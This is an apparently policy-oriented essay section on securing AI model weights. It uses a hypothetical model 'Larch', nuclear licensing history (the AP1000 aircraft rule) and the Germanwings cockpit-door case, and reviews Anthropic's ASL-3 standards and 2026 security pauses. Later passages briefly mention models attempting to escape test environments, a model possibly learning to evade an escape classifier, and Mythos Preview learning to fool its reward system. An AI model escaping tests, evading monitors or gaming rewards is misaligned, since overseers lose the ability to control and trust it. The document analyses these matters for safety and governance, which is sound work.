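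### Where the comparison fails

A reactor's designers can use physics to predict most of its behaviour before construction starts. Larch's developer chooses the model's size, data and training method, but discovers many of its important properties only after training. A regulator therefore couldn't certify Larch's design in advance and expect the result to apply to the trained model. Even two training runs from the same plan might produce models with different weaknesses.

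The other main difference is that a thief can copy Larch and leave the original untouched, so even a perfect inventory of authorised copies can't prove that there are no others. Stealing nuclear material leaves the owner with less of it, so inspectors can discover a loss by measuring what remains. Larch's developer also can't shut down a stolen copy, whereas an operator who finds a fault in a reactor can shut it down, which removes much of the danger even though the fuel still needs cooling.

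The comparison works better if the data centre corresponds to the power plant and the weights to the fuel. The developer can fix the design of a data centre before building it. A regulator could approve a standard design once, check each site separately and require working security before the first valuable checkpoint exists, as a nuclear plant must have working security before the fuel arrives. One review could then serve several models, which makes a process lasting a year or more easier to justify. The regulator should also specify which attackers the security must withstand, as nuclear regulators do, because this practice doesn't depend on whether the hazard is a reactor or a file.

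A reactor's licence also sets a maximum power, and the operator needs an amendment to exceed it. A data centre could similarly have a maximum hazard level. Larch's developer could train there as long as forecasts and regular tests kept Larch below that level, and would have to stop if a checkpoint came close to it. A reactor operator who reaches the limit can turn the power down, but Larch's developer would need something like Nevo's emergency sites, ready before training begins.

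## Adding security after a design is finished

Suppose the emergency site isn't ready, and Larch is already serving customers when a late test shows that its weights need more protection than anyone planned for. The developer has to add security to a system whose chips, buildings and working practices were all chosen for a lower level of security. It can add some controls in a day, but others have to wait for new hardware, and it can't add any to a copy of the weights that is already outside its facilities.

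### What the developer can still add

The times in this table are rough estimates for a developer like Larch's:

| Control | When the developer can still add it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, access rules and monitoring | Within days or weeks, even after launch | They protect only the routes they cover |
| Network limits | Within weeks or months | Existing work depends on open connections |
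| Fewer copies and fewer people with access | Within months | Earlier exposure can't be undone |
| Hardware-based protection | Often only with the next machines | Existing chips can't gain missing features |
| Any control over published or stolen weights | Never | Other people run the copies |

Filters, access rules and monitoring are the easiest to add because they are software around the model. The developer doesn't have to retrain Larch or move it, and can remove a filter that blocks too much. It is harder to make sure that every route to the model goes through them. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August 2026 risk report, the filters did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026, eleven months later,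 although such a control takes days to install. A developer that sends all requests through one gateway from the start is less likely to miss a route.

Network limits are also mostly settings, but engineers can't simply switch them on. Training jobs download software, send logs and fetch data from other sites, and a new block stops all of that until someone has listed the connections the company needs. In 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default as part of a company-wide security effort, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Capping how fast data can leave is even harder once a product has many users.

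The developer can delete a surplus copy of the weights in minutes once it has located it, but finding every copy takes longer, and so does arranging for people to work without access they used to have. Anthropic's effort also reduced the number of automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, which matters more as AI agents do more of the work.

Cutting the number of copies later is much less effective than starting with few. Suppose Larch has 20 copies, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of theft. The chance that someone steals at least one in a year is about 9.5%. If the developer cuts the number to four after the first year, the chance in the second year falls to 2%, but the chance of at least one theft over both years is still about 11%. With four copies from the beginning, it would have been about 4%.

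Hardware-based protection depends on what the chips can already do. If Larch's machines support confidential computing but nobody has turned it on, engineers may be able to adapt the software to use it. If the chips lack the necessary circuits, the developer has to buy or rent other machines and move the model. *AI Security Priorities* treats confidential computing as something to implement, whereas engineers still have to design and build the tamper-proof module for weights, so developers can't retrofit it yet.

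Once a model's weights are public or stolen, the developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. The developer can also warn likely victims, and suppliers of dangerous materials can screen orders more carefully. These measures may reduce the harm considerably, but they don't restore the developer's control over the released or stolen weights.

### A reactor design that had to withstand an airliner

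The NRC certified Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor in January 2006 and later had to apply a new security requirement to the finished design. NRC documents describe what happened in some detail.

Westinghouse applied to amend the design in May 2007, mainly to fill in and correct engineering details. About four months later, the NRC proposed that designers of new reactors consider the impact of a large commercial aircraft. The NRC's final rule, *Consideration of Aircraft Impacts for New Nuclear Power Reactors* (2009), took effect that July. It requires the designer to show that, after such an impact, either the reactor core stays cooled or the containment stays intact. The spent fuel must also stay cooled, or its pool must hold. The designer must show all this with less reliance on operator action.

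The NRC wanted designers to deal with the problem early. Its examples were a wall, a water outlet and a control panel, any of which could make a good emergency response possible if the designer put it in the right place.

The NRC treated plants differently depending on how far along they were. It exempted operating plants because earlier orders already required their owners to prepare for large fires and explosions, and it considered that protection adequate. It also exempted plants with construction permits, because changing a partly built plant could be an unwarranted financial burden. For certified designs that had not yet been built in the United States, such as the AP1000, the NRC agreed with commenters who wanted every newly built plant to comply. A company could do the aircraft assessment for its own plant without waiting for an amended certificate, but the certified design had to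 comply by its first renewal.

This was a sensible compromise, but it depended on the NRC's view that the rule went beyond what adequate protection required. A regulator that found Larch's existing security inadequate couldn't use the same reasoning to exempt data centres already running.

### The new wall reopened old questions

Most of the trouble concerned the AP1000's shield building, which surrounds the steel containment vessel. It blocks radiation, protects the vessel from flying debris and holds up a large tank of emergency cooling water. It also acts as a chimney, drawing air past the vessel to cool it after an accident. The building was all reinforced concrete in the 2006 design, but Westinghouse later changed most of the wall to steel-and-concrete modules.

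Westinghouse says in *ACRS Concludes AP1000 Maintains Robustness of Previously Certified Design and is Safe* that it modified the reactor to meet new requirements, including the one on aircraft. The building was also part of the cooling system, so a stronger wall had to work for cooling as well as security. The NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011) describes related changes to the building's height, its air inlets and the gratings above the chimney opening. Westinghouse had to repeat the safety analyses to confirm that the building would still control the pressure inside the vessel.

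In a letter of 15 October, the NRC (2009) told Westinghouse that the new design needed changes. The company hadn't shown that the steel and concrete in each module would act as a unit, or that the connections to the ordinary concrete sections would hold. Westinghouse also needed a test or a validated analysis for the ring that anchors the roof to the wall. These concerns were about the loads that the building must withstand under the ordinary safety rules, not about the impact of an airliner. Westinghouse had proposed a wall meant to be tougher, but couldn't yet prove that it would withstand those ordinary loads.

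In a press release on the same day, the NRC (2009) said that its staff had been discussing the shield building with Westinghouse since October 2008, before the aircraft rule was final. In December 2010, one NRC staff member formally dissented over the agency's acceptance of a brittle structural model for the wall. The NRC considered the objection but still concluded that the building was safe.

During the new review, the NRC's independent advisory committee also noticed an error in a cooling analysis that the agency had accepted in 2006. When Westinghouse corrected this and other errors, the highest pressure it calculated for an accident rose from 57.8 to 59.2 pounds per square inch, slightly above the limit of 59. The company brought the result back within the limit by counting the heat that some metal gratings already in the design would absorb, so nobody had to change the reactor. Still,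 the error had gone uncorrected for almost five years, and reopening a settled safety case was evidently useful even apart from the new wall.

The NRC certified the amended design on 30 December 2011, about two and a half years after it published the aircraft rule.

### What the late rule cost

The aircraft rule can't have caused all of that delay. Westinghouse's application was two years old when the rule became final, and the amendment contained 15 other technical changes that the NRC thought important enough to discuss separately. They included new reactor pumps, more storage for spent fuel and a system to relieve low pressure in the containment. The accidents at the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011 also led many members of the public to ask for a delay, but the NRC declined.

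The amendment to another design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, is a useful comparison because it dealt specifically with aircraft impact. According to the NRC, the company behind it applied in June 2009. The NRC published the final version as *U.S. Advanced Boiling Water Reactor Aircraft Impact Design Certification Amendment* (2011) in mid-December. That also took about two and a half years, so the AP1000's other changes may not have added much time, or the NRC may take that long to amend any certificate.

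The costs are harder to separate from other costs than the dates are from other delays. At V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where a utility planned two AP1000 reactors, the owner and its contractors disputed who should pay for at least 11 changes costing more than $380 million. *Cost Overruns Hit Another Nuclear Construction Project* (2012), a press release from the campaign group NC WARN, lists modifications to the shield building among them, but also unexpected rock under the site and persistent problems at a factory in Louisiana.

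World Nuclear News' *Agreement on Summer cost overruns* reports that the utility, South Carolina Electric & Gas, settled for a share of $138 million. The utility said the disputed costs came mainly from the late licence. It owned 55% of the project, so the total would be about $250 million if its partner paid in proportion. The aircraft rule caused some of this cost, through the redesign itself and through whatever part of the licence delay came from the shield building. The available figures don't allow a more exact estimate.

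Much larger costs came later and had a different cause. A company executive called the fabrication and delivery of structural modules the "culprit" behind a further delay, according to World Nuclear News' *SCE&G forced to revise Summer schedule*. The builders then expected the reactors to cost $1.2 billion more, according to World Nuclear News' *Cost of Summer AP1000s increases*. The design certified in 2006 already used structural modules, so the factory's problems can't all be due to the aircraft rule.

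The owners abandoned the project in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Even if the rule had caused the entire $380 million in dispute, that would be only about 4% of the total. That share excludes what Westinghouse spent on the redesign and what the delay cost other customers, but it is a good reason to be sceptical of claims that a late security requirement caused a troubled project's whole overrun.

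The rule also came after the AP1000 design was finished but before any AP1000 reactor building had gone up in the United States, so none had to be demolished. Larch's developer would be in a similar position if new security requirements arrived after it had approved the plans for a data centre but before it poured the concrete. If Larch were already running there, meeting the requirements would cost more, and the weights would stay exposed during the work.

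### The locked cockpit

A security control added late can also create a safety hazard. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required airlines to fit cockpit doors that resist bullets and forced entry. US airlines had to finish the work by April 2003.

If both pilots of an Airbus A320 collapsed, the cabin crew could enter an emergency code that opened the cockpit door after a short delay. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot could refuse entry with a switch that also disabled the keypad for several minutes.

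On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525, an A320, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain tried to break down the cockpit door, but it held, as it was designed to.

Airlines could reasonably assume that a pilot outside the cockpit could get back in and intervene, until the new doors allowed the person inside to refuse entry. An earlier warning came in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed in Namibia, killing 33 people.

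A better lock can't easily solve this problem, because a hijacker could force the captain to use any override that always works for the captain. Within days, the European regulator recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 it let airlines decide after assessing the risk, and German airlines dropped the practice the following year. The French investigators' recommendations dealt mainly with pilots' medical fitness.

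Nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented, so we can't reliably compare the lives saved and lost, and the crash doesn't prove that the doors were a mistake. But anyone who adds a lock should check the safety case for every claim that depends on someone getting through the door.

### Who gets locked out of an AI system

In AI, outside evaluators are the people most likely to be locked out. Suppose an independent team fine-tuned Larch in June to test whether further training would bring out dangerous abilities. In September the developer tightens its security and no longer lets outsiders work with the weights. If Larch has changed since June, the team can't repeat the test on the current version, and part of the inability argument rests on evidence about an older one. The developer should reopen the safety case, even though the new security made the weights harder to steal.

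Keeping evaluators out can also weaken security. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that work by the American and British government testers "materially improved the security of our systems". Anthropic has an interest in describing such partnerships favourably, but had little reason to exaggerate how much its own security needed outside help.

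Anthropic's new rules for outside testers involve a similar compromise. Anthropic now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use a sealed environment with no internet access by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. This is reasonable after the summer's incidents, but it also gives Anthropic more influence over how others test its models.

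Monitoring can also limit the evidence an evaluation produces. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The evaluator then learns that the model tried to escape, but not how far it would have got. To find out, the evaluator would need to run a separate test in a replica of the environment that contains nothing valuable.

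The same kind of classifier is riskier during training. If a model gets lower rewards whenever the classifier flags it, it may learn to avoid detection instead of not to escape. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid this incentive. Outsiders can't tell how well the modification works, so a safety case that relies on the classifier should include a test of whether the model has learned to evade it.

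The closest parallel to the captain outside the door is an engineer who can't reach the controls in an emergency. A developer that removes standing access and requires two people to approve access makes theft harder, but may also leave the person on call at night unable to stop Larch. The developer can avoid this by giving on-call staff a stop button that grants no access to the weights. Whenever the access rules change, it should test the button under the new rules.

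### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic classifies its protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL. On 22 May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 standards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. The deployment standard aimed to prevent the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the security standard aimed to prevent theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standards for Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It also argued that adopting the standards early would simplify later releases and let it improve the protections with experience. This is a good way to avoid waiting for conclusive tests, since the developer adds the controls when it becomes uncertain whether they are needed.

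Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for sensitive access and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. It called the limits on outgoing data preliminary, which suggests that the hardest part of the network security work was unfinished at launch.

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the scope of the security standard. Under the revised policy, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders", a group that included employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic presented the change as minor, but its significance depends largely on how many employees had such access.

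A company could reasonably leave protection against insiders for a later level, because protecting weights from people who need to work with them is much harder than protecting them from outsiders and may require organising research differently. But RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a reader who assumed ASL-3 and SL3 were roughly equivalent would overestimate the protection ASL-3 provides.

A company that falls short of a security requirement just before a launch can delay the launch, finish the work or change the requirement. The public record doesn't establish that Anthropic would have failed the earlier version, but the timing of the change was poor in any case, because making it eight days before activation made a failure harder to rule out. If Larch's safety case assumed that employees couldn't steal the weights, a similar change would invalidate that assumption even if nothing in the data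 centre changed. The developer should therefore treat a narrower security standard as seriously as a broken control.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI introduced new security requirements in August 2026, after it found that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. This late change was more disruptive because it interrupted work already under way. But the company paused only the Astra work that did not meet the requirements, which was probably less disruptive than a complete stop. Larch's developer could prepare for a similar change by recording which security level each job meets. It would then know within hours which jobs it had to stop, without inspecting every job while the model kept running.

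Anthropic's largest security effort of the year began in early April, well before the summer's incidents. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

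Anthropic gave three reasons. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its use of autonomous agents had outgrown its access controls, and it was building new infrastructure very quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* similarly warns that many of the company's goals will need large efforts across many departments.

If an engineer costs $500,000 a year, three months of work by 150 engineers has a direct cost of roughly $19 million. The delayed products and research may well have cost more. The direct cost is still tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that Nevo estimates for full-scale SL5 facilities. A company can also reassign engineers within a week, but it can't use a facility it hasn't built.

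The 150-engineer effort strengthened Anthropic's own systems but missed a contractor's test environment, where the company's models were running with fewer safeguards. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the three incidents it reported in July, which happened in that environment. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

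Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones. It said it had relied largely on the test environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. While the tests were stopped, it added live monitoring and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It had resumed both outside and internal evaluations by 31 August. By pausing the outside evaluations, the company temporarily gave up some independent evidence about its models to make that evidence safer to collect.

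The company also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or an improved classifier. Anthropic hasn't published the cost of these pauses.

Two earlier interruptions at Anthropic suggest how much timing matters, although they concerned training quality more than security. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its reward system, so they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lost three days of training. By April, the problems had spread through the software that supplied the training tasks, and Anthropic froze changes to those tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. The two problems differed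 in scale, so the comparison isn't exact, but the February fix sacrificed little training because a recent, clean checkpoint still existed.
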